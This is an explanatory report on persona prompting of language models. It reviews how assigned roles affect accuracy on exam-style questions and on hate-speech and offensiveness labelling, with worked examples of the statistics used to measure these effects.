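# Persona prompting of language models: its effect on task behaviour and its use in text classification

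## What is a persona prompt, and how is its effect measured?

A persona prompt is text that assigns a language model an identity or role before the model gets its task. (A language model is a program that continues a text by computing which words are likely to come next.) The prompt may be as short as "You are a lawyer" or as long as a page of biography. Developers use roles to set an assistant's tone, researchers use them to simulate survey respondents, and many people use them in the hope of better answers. The practice is nearly as old as ChatGPT. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) cites a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 that recommended the formula "Act as a {role}". *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) notes that ChatGPT's own default instructions include the line "You are a helpful assistant".

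### Where the role goes

A chat model receives its prompt as a series of messages, beginning with a system prompt that contains the application developer's instructions, followed by a message from the user. OpenAI calls the system prompt a "developer message" and trains its models to prioritize it over user messages. It compares the developer message to a function that sets the rules, and the user message to the arguments the function takes as input. The role usually comes at the start of the developer message, under the heading "Identity", before the instructions and examples.

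Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, put "You are a {persona}" in the system message of the three models that accepted one. For the other four, they put it at the top of the prompt, followed by an empty line. Zheng and colleagues also tried "You are talking to a/an {role}", which describes the audience, not the model. In this report, "persona prompt" means only text about who the model is, so it excludes this related technique.

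Researchers work mostly with three kinds of persona. An expert persona describes someone skilled in a field, such as "You are an expert in biology." A demographic persona gives traits such as age, gender, ethnicity or political view, as in "You are a woman." A language model writes a data-derived persona by summarising a group of example texts. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (2025) groups the examples into clusters using a sentence encoder, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts have similar numbers. A language model then summarises each cluster. A cluster of match reports might yield "You are a sports reporter who gives the result first and keeps sentences short."

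The term "persona" is loosely defined. "Lawyer" implies both a skill and a social position. One study reviewed by Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues even assigned a model the role of a coin for a coin-flipping task.

### What a role does to the output

Without a role, the model gives each possible output y, such as a label, a probability p(y | x), the probability of y given the input x. Adding a role description g to the prompt replaces this with p(y | g, x). The model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, do not change.

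A language model produces each word of an answer in two stages. It first computes a probability for every possible next word. For the text "The dog jumped over the", Google's *Prompt design strategies* gives the example of 0.77 for "fence", 0.12 for "ledge", and lower probabilities for other words. A decoding rule then picks one word. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the pick, and at temperature 0 the rule always takes the most probable word. A role affects the probabilities, but a reader sees only the chosen words.

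Counting changed labels can miss a large shift in a model's probabilities and pick up a small one. Suppose a model labels reviews as positive or negative at temperature 0. For one review, adding a role raises the probability of "positive" from 0.55 to 0.70. The label stays "positive", so the count of changed labels does not increase. For another review, the role raises the probability from 0.48 to 0.52, and the label changes from "negative" to "positive".

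*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a finer measure, the log odds, log p(A) − log p(B), where A and B are the two permitted answers. The persona effect is the difference in log odds when the model is asked the same question under two prompts that differ in one trait, such as high or low tolerance for risk. In the example above, the shift that left the label unchanged measures 0.65, and the shift that flipped it measures 0.16.

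Researchers cannot always get these probabilities. *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's guide to its newest models, states that developers must remove both the temperature setting and the request for word probabilities. Anyone studying persona prompts on those models therefore has to count labels and run the same prompt several times to measure how often the answer changes.

### Changed, improved, or changed as the role implies

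To measure a persona prompt's effect, one can ask whether the model's outputs changed, whether they improved, and whether they changed in the way the role implies. People often treat these as one question, but an answer to one settles little about the others. For example, a model in the role of someone with a primary-school education may start to miss physics questions, so its outputs change as the role implies but get worse. A model that solves more algebra problems after reading that its favourite colour is green has improved, but nothing about the colour explains why.

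Luz de Araujo and colleagues quantified similar distinctions. Let M(p, T) be the share of correct answers on task T under persona p, and let M(∅, T) be that share with no persona.

- Expertise advantage is M(p, T) − M(∅, T) for an expert persona. They require it to be zero or more. They do not require a gain, on the ground that a good model should be competent without an instruction to be so.
- Robustness is the lowest value of that difference among personas with no bearing on the task, such as names and favourite colours. It should be zero. (The worst of a dozen noisy results will tend to fall below zero by luck, so this number needs a significance test, which they apply.)
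- Fidelity compares the order in which personas ought to rank with the order in which they do, using Kendall's τ: the number of pairs in the expected order minus the number in the reverse order, divided by the number of pairs. A broad, a focused and a niche expert make three pairs. If two come out as expected and one reversed, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

Whether a persona prompt improves the output also depends on what the researcher scores. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, gave eight models the same open-ended tasks with and without a role. With a role, seven of the eight models showed more expert depth in their answers, but compliance with checkable instructions, such as a word limit or a forbidden keyword, fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight.

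### Scoring a labelled task

Scoring is simpler for labelled tasks because each item comes with a reference answer, either a known fact or a label from human annotators. Accuracy is the share of items where the model's answer matches the reference.

Accuracy misleads when one label is rare. Take 1,000 posts of which 50 are abusive. A model that calls every post harmless is 95% accurate and useless. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, deals with this by combining precision (the share of the model's "abusive" labels that are right) with recall (the share of abusive posts it finds):

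F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model that flags nothing finds no abusive posts and has an F1 of 0. If, under some role, it finds 40 of the 50 and raises 60 false alarms, its precision is 0.40, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.53, while its accuracy drops to 93%. The role lowers accuracy but greatly raises F1, so a claim that a role "helps" means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

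The next problem is luck. Because the same items go through the model twice, once with the role and once without, the results fall into four cells. Here is an invented case with 1,000 items and two possible labels:

| | Right with the role | Wrong with the role |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the role | 775 | 25 |
| Wrong without the role | 40 | 160 |

The role corrects 40 answers and breaks 25. So 65 answers change, and accuracy rises from 80.0% to 81.5%. McNemar's test asks whether a gain of this size could easily be chance. It ignores the 935 items where nothing changed, since they carry no information about which prompt is better. If the role made no difference to accuracy, each changed answer would be as likely to be a correction as a breakage, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

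(40 − 25)² / (40 + 25) = 225 / 65 = 3.46

The statistic is below the usual threshold of 3.84, which chance alone would exceed one time in twenty, so the gain is not significant. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 0.1 points to a gain of about 3.1, so they do not rule out an effect. If the role had corrected 15 answers and made no right answers wrong, accuracy would have risen by the same 1.5 points, but the statistic would have been 15, far above the threshold. Because two studies can report the same gain with evidence of very different strength, it helps to know how many answers the role corrected and how many it made wrong, as well as the two accuracies.

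The more roles a study tests, the more likely it is that some will appear to work by chance. If 162 roles had no effect, about eight would still be expected to look significant at a 5% threshold. Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions and found none significantly better than using no role.

### Why a no-persona baseline is not enough

All of this requires a no-persona baseline, which is the same model doing the same task without the role description. According to the review in *Principled Personas*, some early studies had no such baseline. A baseline can show that the answers changed, but not why. Adding "You are a lawyer" gives the model a role, but it also makes the prompt four words longer. Small, meaningless changes in wording affect language models' answers, so some of the apparent effect of the lawyer role may come from adding any sentence at all.

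Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) controlled for the effect of a prompt's wording. They tested seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, with 162 personas from 12 categories such as gender, religion, profession and political ideology. They also tested each model with no persona and with 30 control personas, which were "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it written by GPT-4. Since the control personas all mean the same thing, any difference in results among them must come from wording. The models always gave their most probable answer, which removed the randomness of sampling. The tasks included factual and exam questions, attitude questionnaires, and rating 626 tweets for offensiveness and racism.

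The real personas spread the models' scores more widely than the paraphrases did on every model and dataset, so rewording alone does not explain their effect. Scores with the paraphrases mostly stayed close to the no-persona result. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, GPT-3.5's scores with its best and worst personas differed by 38.56 percentage points. Averaged over the three question-answering datasets, the gap was 20.77 points for GPT-3.5 and 4.58 for GPT-4, the strongest model.

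The questionnaire results show most clearly why a control is needed. Across the 49 combinations of seven models and seven attitudes, the real personas produced significantly different responses in 44, and the paraphrases of "helpful assistant" did so in 35. A researcher who ran a significance test without a control group would have attributed to roles much of an effect that rephrasing also produces.

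The design has two weaknesses. First, the gap between the best and worst prompts grows with the number of prompts tested, so 162 personas would show a wider range than 30 paraphrases even if both came from the same distribution. The clustering of the paraphrases around the baseline is therefore better evidence than the difference in range. Second, the control covers the wordings of only one, rather bland role, and other roles may be more sensitive to wording. For example, Gemma-7b, one of the smaller models, refused to answer 28.73% of the time as a "black person" and 3.00% of the time as an "african-american person".

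*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compares the variation in results across three wordings of one demographic persona with the variation across four designs of simulated participant, using two human experiments and two models. The range across wordings was smaller than the range across designs in all four cases, but the margin varied widely, from 1.3 points against 8.1 to 2.4 against 3.2. In the last case, a researcher would have learned very little from comparing designs with one wording each.

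### What the laboratories advise

The companies that build the models now make weaker claims about roles. In November 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, still described a role as "the most powerful way to use system prompts" and listed "Enhanced accuracy" first among the benefits. Its main example was a contract review that became much sharper when the prompt gave Claude the role of a company's general counsel. That prompt also included the contract's purpose and a request for a professional opinion, so the comparison doesn't show how much the role contributed. Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, claims only that a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone" and that a single sentence is enough to make a difference.

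OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Its *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers that personality text controls how the assistant sounds, should be short, and cannot replace clear goals and success criteria. The GPT-6.2 guide gives advice on tone and on finishing tasks, but not on roles.

Google Cloud lists a persona as an optional part of a prompt and tells developers to define it in the system instructions. It warns that Gemini 3 adheres closely to an assigned persona and sometimes ignores instructions that conflict with it. Ji and colleagues measured a similar effect in Gemini 3 Flash, whose instruction-following accuracy fell by 29 points when they gave it a role.

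## Do expert roles make answers more accurate?

When Anthropic listed "Enhanced accuracy" among the benefits of giving a model a role, some research supported the claim. Several papers from 2023 reported that language models answer better when given expert roles. Larger studies with better controls have since found little or no gain in accuracy on questions with known answers, and losses on some.

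### The early positive reports

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, tested GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 12 sets of reasoning questions. Their prompt was a short staged conversation in which the user told the model that it was an excellent maths teacher, the model accepted the role, and the user then asked the question. The researchers had picked the model's acceptance from several sampled replies. Accuracy rose on ten of the 12 sets and hardly changed on the other two, where it was already above 97%. It rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of 254 algebra problems with five options each, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words.

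The team also tried other roles on two sets of maths problems, with these accuracies in percent:

| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 53.5 | 75.3 |
| Math teacher | 63.8 | 83.8 |
| Mathematician | 60.2 | 82.3 |
| Police | 59.8 | 82.3 |
| Farmer | 59.8 | 82.2 |
| Doctor | 56.3 | 74.4 |
| Writer | 55.5 | 82.0 |
| Careless student | 51.6 | 68.7 |
| Math rookie | 45.3 | 72.9 |

The teacher role added 10.3 points on AQuA and 8.5 on SVAMP, while the farmer role added 6.3 and 6.9. The mathematician role beat the farmer role on AQuA by 0.4 points, which is one question. Most of the teacher role's gain therefore came from something other than expertise in mathematics. Wording also affected accuracy. A bare "you are a math teacher" reached 57.1% on AQuA, and the rest of the gain came from adding praise and a staged reply. The enthusiastic last sentence of that reply added six correct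 answers.

The letter puzzle needs no expertise. GPT-3.5 usually answered straight away without a role, but worked through the words in turn when given one. Kong and colleagues conclude that the role triggers step-by-step reasoning. The plain instruction "Let's think step by step" also raised accuracy on the puzzle, to 53.2%.

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, tested personas on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They asked Vicuna-13B, a small open model, "If you were a {persona}, which answer would you choose?" The model did best as an expert in the question's subject, followed by experts in neighbouring subjects and then experts in unrelated ones. But the study did not include a prompt without a persona, and its neutral comparison was the average of the personas "student",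 "average student", "person" and "average person". Being told to answer as an "average student" or an expert in the wrong field may well lower a model's accuracy. The results therefore show that some personas work better than others, but not whether any persona works better than none.

The strongest claim came from Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), who wrote in *ExpertPrompting* that good prompts can "drastically" improve answers. For each instruction, GPT-3.5 first wrote a paragraph-long expert identity, such as a physicist specialised in atomic structure, and then answered in that identity. GPT-4 compared 500 pairs of answers without an answer key, and preferred the expert answer in 48.5% of cases and the ordinary one in 23%. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108, so a bias towards longer answers would have produced the same result. Researchers still use models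 as judges, though *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) at least has its judge score accuracy separately from qualities such as clarity and depth.

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tested expert prompts on questions with known answers. They picked 750 reasoning questions by hand, to avoid the faulty items common in such collections, and ran them through six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Accuracy rose by only 1% on average, which was not significant (p = 0.21), though this does not rule out a small real gain. The result is compatible with the preference that Xu and colleagues found, since an answer can be fuller without being more often right.

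Luz de Araujo and colleagues later reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. They found missing no-persona baselines and unequal comparisons, such as one where a stronger model processed the answers given in a role. Fifteen of the 21 papers tested only OpenAI models, often without recording which version.

### A finding that reversed

The study of 162 roles by Zheng and colleagues has two versions with opposite conclusions. The 2023 version, *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?*, reported that roles improved performance by at least 20% over a prompt without one. The 2024 version concluded in its title that personas in system prompts "do not improve performances of large language models". For the second version, the team kept the FLAN-T5 model family but replaced LLaMA-2 and OPT with Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The newer models may explain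 the reversal, though the set of prompts also changed.

The later version covers nine open models from these four families and 2,410 MMLU questions in 26 subjects. No role significantly beat the baseline, and some fell below it. Most of the models had to reply with only the option number, so a role could not help them by prompting them to write out intermediate steps. If roles helped GPT-3.5 mainly in that way, these results are compatible with those of Kong and colleagues.

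Matching the role to the subject made a small difference. A lawyer did better than a doctor on law questions, for example, but the average advantage of a matching role was only 0.4 percentage points, or about ten questions over the whole set. That advantage is over roles that don't match, so it gives no reason to prefer a matching role to no role. In the 2023 version, telling the model whom it was talking to worked a little better than telling it who it was, and starting the prompt with "Imagine" made both worse. This is weak evidence, given what happened to that version's main finding.

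### Finding the best role for each question

Even if no role helps everywhere, each question may have a role that suits it. Zheng and colleagues tested this on the largest model in each of the four families by checking, after the fact, whether any of the 162 roles had led to the right answer to each question. Picking the best role for each question in this way gave far higher accuracy than using no role, and they treat that accuracy as the upper limit of what roles could achieve.

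That upper limit is misleading, because such a gain would appear even if roles carried no information. Imagine a model that gets 650 of 1,000 questions right and 200 wrong whatever the prompt. On the remaining 150, each new wording has an independent 50% chance of producing the right answer, so each role scores about 725 in total. Choosing the best role for each question in hindsight raises the score to 800, because the chance that all 162 roles fail on any given question among the 150 is 1 in 2^162, which is practically zero. Accuracy rises from 72.5% to 80% even though the roles only vary the wording. Ten roles would be nearly enough, since the chance that all ten fail on such a question is 1 in 1,024. A fair test would also choose the best of 162 paraphrases of a plain prompt for each question and compare the two totals.

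The more informative result is what happens when a method has to choose the role without seeing the answer. Zheng and colleagues set aside a fifth of the questions for testing and tried several methods on them:

- Use the role that had done best on the training questions, either overall or among roles from the question's own field.
- Use the role whose description most resembles the question.
- Train a small classifier to recognise the question's subject, then take the best role for that subject. The classifier named the right subject 78.1% of the time, where a random guess would manage 5.2%.
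- Train a classifier to predict directly which roles would succeed.

Most of these methods did only marginally better than a role drawn at random, and on Qwen2.5-72B they did worse. The subject classifier usually recognised the subject, so its failure suggests that knowing the subject helps little in choosing a role.

The classifier that predicted roles directly had a high F1 score, 0.77 for Qwen2.5-72B, but this is probably because the roles performed so similarly. On Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral, the roles mostly got the same questions right. When nearly every role answers an easy question correctly, a classifier can score well by predicting success for all of them, without identifying which role is best.

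Kim, Yang and Jung, in *Persona is a Double-Edged Sword*, try to keep the corrections a persona produces without the errors it introduces. They run each question with and without a persona and combine the two solutions. This takes only two attempts per question, but the method still needs a way to choose which answer to trust when they differ.

### Nine models on 27 tasks

Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, putting 21,575 questions to nine open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their 27 tasks cover school and competition mathematics, professional exams, logic puzzles and popular misconceptions. Each model answered at temperature 0.

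The experiments used two kinds of expert. A static expert has one description for the whole task, such as "You are an expert in biology." For a dynamic expert, another model reads each question and writes a description at one of three levels: broad ("history"), focused ("ancient history") or niche ("Minoan civilization").

Expertise Advantage, the accuracy with an expert persona minus the accuracy with no persona, was positive or not significant in 78 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B had the best results. Dynamic experts never significantly lowered its accuracy, and focused experts significantly raised it in 37% of tasks. By contrast, niche experts lowered Gemma-2-27B's accuracy in 22% of tasks and raised it in half as many.

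The 78 to 100% can include tasks where the expert role lowered accuracy, so the common reading that the role did no harm in them is slightly too generous. For example, there are only 200 logic puzzles. If a role breaks 14 correct answers and fixes 6 wrong ones, accuracy falls by 4 points, but the drop is not statistically significant and the study would count the task as a success.

A regression over all models and tasks found significant gains for focused and niche experts. Broad and static experts had positive effects too small to distinguish from zero. This is the best evidence in favour of expert roles, but the gains may not come from the role itself. Gemma-2-27B wrote the descriptions after seeing the question, so they can contain help that has little to do with identity. "You are an expert in elastic collisions" identifies which part of physics a small model should apply. One of the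 samples that guided Gemma even includes an instruction on how to solve the task. For questions where a text contradicts well-known facts, it describes an expert in applying information from the text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". Separating the effect of the role from the effect of this help would require a control such as "This question is about elastic collisions", which mentions no expert.

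The study also checked Fidelity, whether personas' performance ranks as their descriptions imply. Education had the clearest effect. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy rose with the persona's schooling in 51 to 88% of tasks. The smaller Llama and Gemma models and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant relation. Degree of specialisation made no significant difference in 74 to 88% of tasks. In most tasks, experts in the right field, a related field and an unrelated field performed about the same.

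Pooled over all tasks, each step up in education added 0.7 percentage points, each step in specialisation 0.8, and each step in closeness to the subject 0.2. A matching expert is two steps closer than an unrelated one, a difference of 0.4 points. Zheng and colleagues found the same difference with other roles and a different, though overlapping, set of models. A matching role seems to be better than a mismatched one, but few users would notice the difference.

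### Names, colours and chance

Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models an irrelevant detail, either one of 12 names or one of six favourite colours, and accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Such details had a significant effect in 14 to 59% of tasks, depending on the model. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

These percentages use the Robustness metric, which takes the worst result among the names or among the colours and so tends to fall below zero by chance. Suppose a task has 800 questions, about the average here, and a name has no real effect but happens to change the result on 6% of them, with each change equally likely to help or hurt. The net effect of those 48 changes will typically differ from zero by about √48, or 7 questions, which is 0.9 percentage points. A single name's result is as likely to be above zero as below, but the worst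 of 12 will on average be 1.0 to 1.4 points below zero, depending on how strongly the 12 results are correlated. On a task with 200 questions, the same rate of change gives 2 to 3 points.

The researchers guard against this with a binomial test at the 5% level, but they do not mention correcting for having picked the worst case. With a two-sided test, a harmless name has a 2.5% chance of producing a significant drop. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 12 such names does so is 1 − 0.975^12, or 26%. For six colours it is 14%. These are upper estimates, because all the names are compared with the same baseline, so their results tend to rise and fall together.

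The lowest figure in the study is also 14%, for colours in Qwen2.5-3B, so there is no evidence that colours matter for that model. The highest figure is 59%, for colours in Llama-3.1-70B and names in Llama-3.1-8B, and chance does not easily explain either result. The result for names is less secure because, if the test was one-sided, chance alone could produce a significant drop in up to 46% of tasks.

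The regression, which uses every name and colour rather than only the worst case, also shows a significant drop on average. A loss of nearly 30 points is also far too large to be luck. Even on the 200 logic puzzles, it would mean a net loss of almost 60 questions, whereas chance would typically account for about 14 if a name had changed the result on every puzzle. The effect is therefore real, but it need not mean that the model knows less under one name than under another. The study used text patterns to extract each answer, so a persona could have lowered the score just by making the model lay out its answers differently.

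Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried three remedies. They told the model that irrelevant attributes should not affect its answers, had it answer without a persona and then revise the answer in the role, or did both. In models with at least 70 billion parameters, these remedies brought Robustness closer to zero and kept the benefit of expert personas. In smaller models, they tended to make things worse. Revision also weakened Fidelity, probably because the model stayed close to its first answer. If only accuracy matters, leaving out the irrelevant detail is simpler than any of the three and takes less computation.

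### What newer tests add

The models in these studies are from 2024 or earlier. More recent evidence is mixed. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found lower MMLU accuracy with every version of an expert persona tested. But Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report gains of up to 44 points across 20 models and seven benchmarks in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, using prompts that combine an expert role with an instruction to think step by step.

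The 44-point gain was for Gemma3-12B on AQuA, where accuracy rose from 23.2% to 67.3% when the model was given a role. The low score without a role is more likely due to the scoring than to the model. That score is close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options, yet the model solved more than 85% of the school maths problems in GSM8K without a role. The researchers' program takes the first piece of text that fits the expected format, such as a capital letter from A to E, and that letter may come from the working instead of the final answer.

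Some other results in the study support this suspicion. In the role of a poet, Gemma2-9B scored 3.9% on AQuA. Random guessing would score about five times as high, so the program must have failed to find the intended answer in most of the model's replies. Large differences between roles in this study may therefore mostly reflect how the model phrased its replies rather than which problems it could solve.

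Khan and colleagues also selected prompts in hindsight, showing only the best combination of role and position in the prompt for each model and benchmark. For each open model, they tested two roles from a fixed list in three positions each, so they compared six role prompts with two baselines. If all eight prompts differed only by luck, a role prompt would score highest 75% of the time. The researchers report that their method beat the stronger baseline in about two-thirds of cases. The real prompts are not interchangeable, but the comparison shows that a two-thirds success rate is weak evidence for the method. They ran no significance tests on individual results and advise caution about single-digit gains.

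The effects were much smaller for GPT-4.1, which was released in 2025 and is among the newest models in the study. The best prompt with a role from the fixed list beat the better of the two baselines by 7.2 points on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that call for common sense, and by 2.4 points on AQuA. On the other five benchmarks, the difference ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.0, even with the best prompt chosen after the results were known.

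Khan and colleagues left out reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. If roles helped GPT-3.5 mostly by getting it to write out its steps, they should help reasoning models less, since those models do this without being told to.

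## Do roles change the labels a model gives to text?

Unlike the questions in the studies above, many text classification tasks have no answer that a researcher could look up. Whether a post is hateful or an email is polite depends partly on the reader, and the reference labels come from human annotators who often disagree.

Researchers can use a persona prompt to predict either the label that most annotators chose or the label chosen by the kind of person the persona describes. Suppose 100 people read a joke and 70 call it harmless, but 15 of the 20 readers over 60 call it offensive. If a model in the role of a 65-year-old answers "offensive", it matches most of the older readers, as intended, but a study that scores against the majority label will count the answer as a mistake.

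### Hate speech under 21 personas

Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, scored three models against the majority label on 500 social media posts from HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators label each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Each of the 21 personas had a single trait, such as "female", "Muslim" or "somewhat lonely", from seven categories: age, gender, education, race, religion, political view and loneliness. The prompt told the model to take on the role of such a person, think aloud in character, and then give a label and the words that had led to it. The baseline prompt requested the same output without a persona.

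The labels run from mild to severe, so the researchers measured error in steps along that scale. Calling a normal post offensive is an error of one step, and calling it hate speech is two. On Mistral-Medium, 11 of the 21 personas significantly reduced the average error. The atheist persona, for example, reduced it to 0.55 steps per post, from 0.72 without a persona. On Qwen3-32B, 16 of the 21 significantly increased the error. The error changed least on GPT-OSS-120B. Chance alone would make about one result in 21 significant, so it does not explain the counts for Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B.

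The improvement on Mistral-Medium looks smaller when measured by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Macro-F1 was 0.456 without a role and averaged 0.459 across the personas. The two measures can differ because changing a normal post's label from "hate speech" to "offensive" halves the error, but the label is still wrong. On Qwen3-32B both measures got worse, with macro-F1 falling from 0.509 to 0.438.

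The traits themselves probably didn't cause most of this. The personas included opposites, such as male and female or left-wing and right-wing, but hardly any of them helped Qwen3-32B. All 21 prompts also shared a long passage, absent from the baseline, telling the model to imagine a whole life shaped by the trait and to consider that person's emotions and sensitivities. The paraphrase test in the first section showed that wording alone can change a model's answers. A better control would have kept the passage and described only "a real person".

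### Why milder roles scored better

All three models rated the posts as more harmful than annotators did, with or without a role. Annotators labelled 60% of the posts normal. Yang and colleagues report the full spread of labels for the left-wing, right-wing and centrist personas, and no model labelled more than 29% of the posts normal in any of these roles. GPT-OSS-120B labelled more than half of the merely offensive posts as hate speech under almost every persona.

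When a model flags too much, any role that makes it more lenient will bring it closer to the annotators. Mistral-Medium labelled 53% of posts as hate speech in the left-wing role and 32% in the right-wing role, while the annotators labelled 25%. The right-wing role had the lower error, but this is not evidence that the model judged individual posts better in that role. The best personas overall, which included "male", "white", "atheist" and "not lonely", also over-flagged less.

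The results for different kinds of post support the same conclusion. The "not lonely" role reduced the total error in Mistral-Medium's labels by about 83 steps over the 500 posts. About 76 of those steps came from the 294 posts that the study lists as having no target group, most of which the annotators had called normal. A clearer definition of "normal" would be a more direct way to reduce false alarms than telling the model that it isn't lonely.

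### What agreement between personas shows

To find out how much the choice of trait mattered, Yang and colleagues compared personas within each category using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two personas each call half of 100 posts offensive. If they chose those posts at random, they would differ on about 50 posts. If they actually differ on 10, alpha is 1 − 10/50, or 0.80. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For ordered labels such as these, the formula gives more weight to larger disagreements. Researchers commonly treat 0.80 as good agreement and 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value.

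| Category | GPT-OSS-120B | Mistral-Medium | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Loneliness | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Religion | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Education | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Race | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Gender | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Political view | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

On GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-Medium, changing the trait made little difference except for political view. The role prompt may still have changed the labels, because alpha compares personas with one another and not with the baseline. Mistral-Medium's personas mostly agreed with each other but differed from the model without a role, as one would expect if the wording shared by the role prompts caused most of the change. Qwen3-32B's low alpha values are harder to interpret because the models ran at their default sampling settings, so some of the disagreement may be randomness that would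 also appear if the same persona labelled the posts twice.

High agreement between personas is also partly realistic, because real demographic groups differ only slightly on average. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which many people had judged the same texts. Two annotators agreed 63 to 71% of the time, and sharing a demographic group raised that by at most 3.1 percentage points. Individuals therefore differ a great deal, even within a group. The male and female personas on Mistral-Medium agreed on 83% of posts, even though they chose from three labels and the annotators from two. The main thing the personas fail to reproduce is the disagreement between individuals.

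### The words chosen as reasons

HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that made a post hateful or offensive. Yang and colleagues used an F1 score to compare these with the words each model picked. No persona significantly raised the score on any model, and several significantly lowered it. On average, the score fell slightly on Mistral-Medium (from 0.661 to 0.646) and Qwen3-32B (from 0.677 to 0.662), and hardly changed on GPT-OSS-120B.

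Even where a role improved the labels, it did not bring the model's stated reasons closer to the annotators'. This is consistent with the role changing how severely the model labelled text, rather than which words influenced its labels. But the stated reasons are weak evidence of how the model chose its labels, since a model can list words that did not affect its choice.

### Does a persona match the group it names?

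HateXplain does not record who its annotators were, so it cannot be used to test whether the "Muslim" persona labels posts as Muslims do. To compare personas with the people they describe, Yang and colleagues used 500 commonsense questions and 263 sentences from film reviews. Six groups of annotators had labelled these, one younger and one older group for each of three ethnicities (African American, Hispanic and white). The researchers wrote 12 personas that combined an age, a gender and an ethnicity, such as "a 25-year-old Caucasian male", and compared each persona's labels with those of the matching group.

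Personas that matched a group did not bring the models' labels significantly closer to that group's. Some moved Qwen3-32B's labels further away, and the persona of a young Black woman lowered its score on the film reviews by 9.2 points. The persona whose labels best matched a group's was often not the one that described the group. However, these tasks leave little room for a group effect. All three models already scored above 0.95 on the film reviews without a role, and people of different ages and ethnicities probably agree on whether a reviewer liked a film.

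Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, chose tasks on which groups do differ. They took 1,000 human ratings of how polite work emails are and 1,000 of how offensive Reddit comments are. Eight models rated the same texts with a plain prompt, with a persona giving the annotator's gender, age and education, and with ten rated examples in place of a persona. The researchers then compared the models' average judgment for each demographic group with the human average. The table gives the mean error in percentage points:

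| Model | Politeness, plain | Politeness, persona | Offensiveness, plain | Offensiveness, persona | Offensiveness, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 13.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.6 | 5.3 | 15.1 | 13.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0 | 6.6 | 37.7 | 41.4 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.5 | 14.5 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 5.3 |
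| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 14.3 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.2 | 13.2 | 45.9 | 64.3 | 21.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 67.3 | 68.7 | 34.1 |

Mehrotra and colleagues call persona prompting the most variable of the three methods and frequently the worst. This fits the offensiveness task, where the persona prompt had the largest error for five of the eight models. On politeness, however, it had the smallest error for three of them, and its results varied no more than those of the plain prompt. The comparison also favoured the prompt with examples, because the examples showed the models what real people consider offensive or polite. Personas reduced the error relative to the plain prompt in six of 16 comparisons, and by more than two points only for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on politeness.

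The largest errors come from over-flagging and have little to do with demographic groups. Annotators found about 32% of the comments offensive, so Mistral Large 3 must have flagged nearly all of them to be wrong by 67 points. Personas made over-flagging worse for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3 8B, but on HateXplain they mostly made Mistral-Medium more lenient. A role can evidently shift a model's threshold for flagging text in either direction, depending on the model and the prompt.

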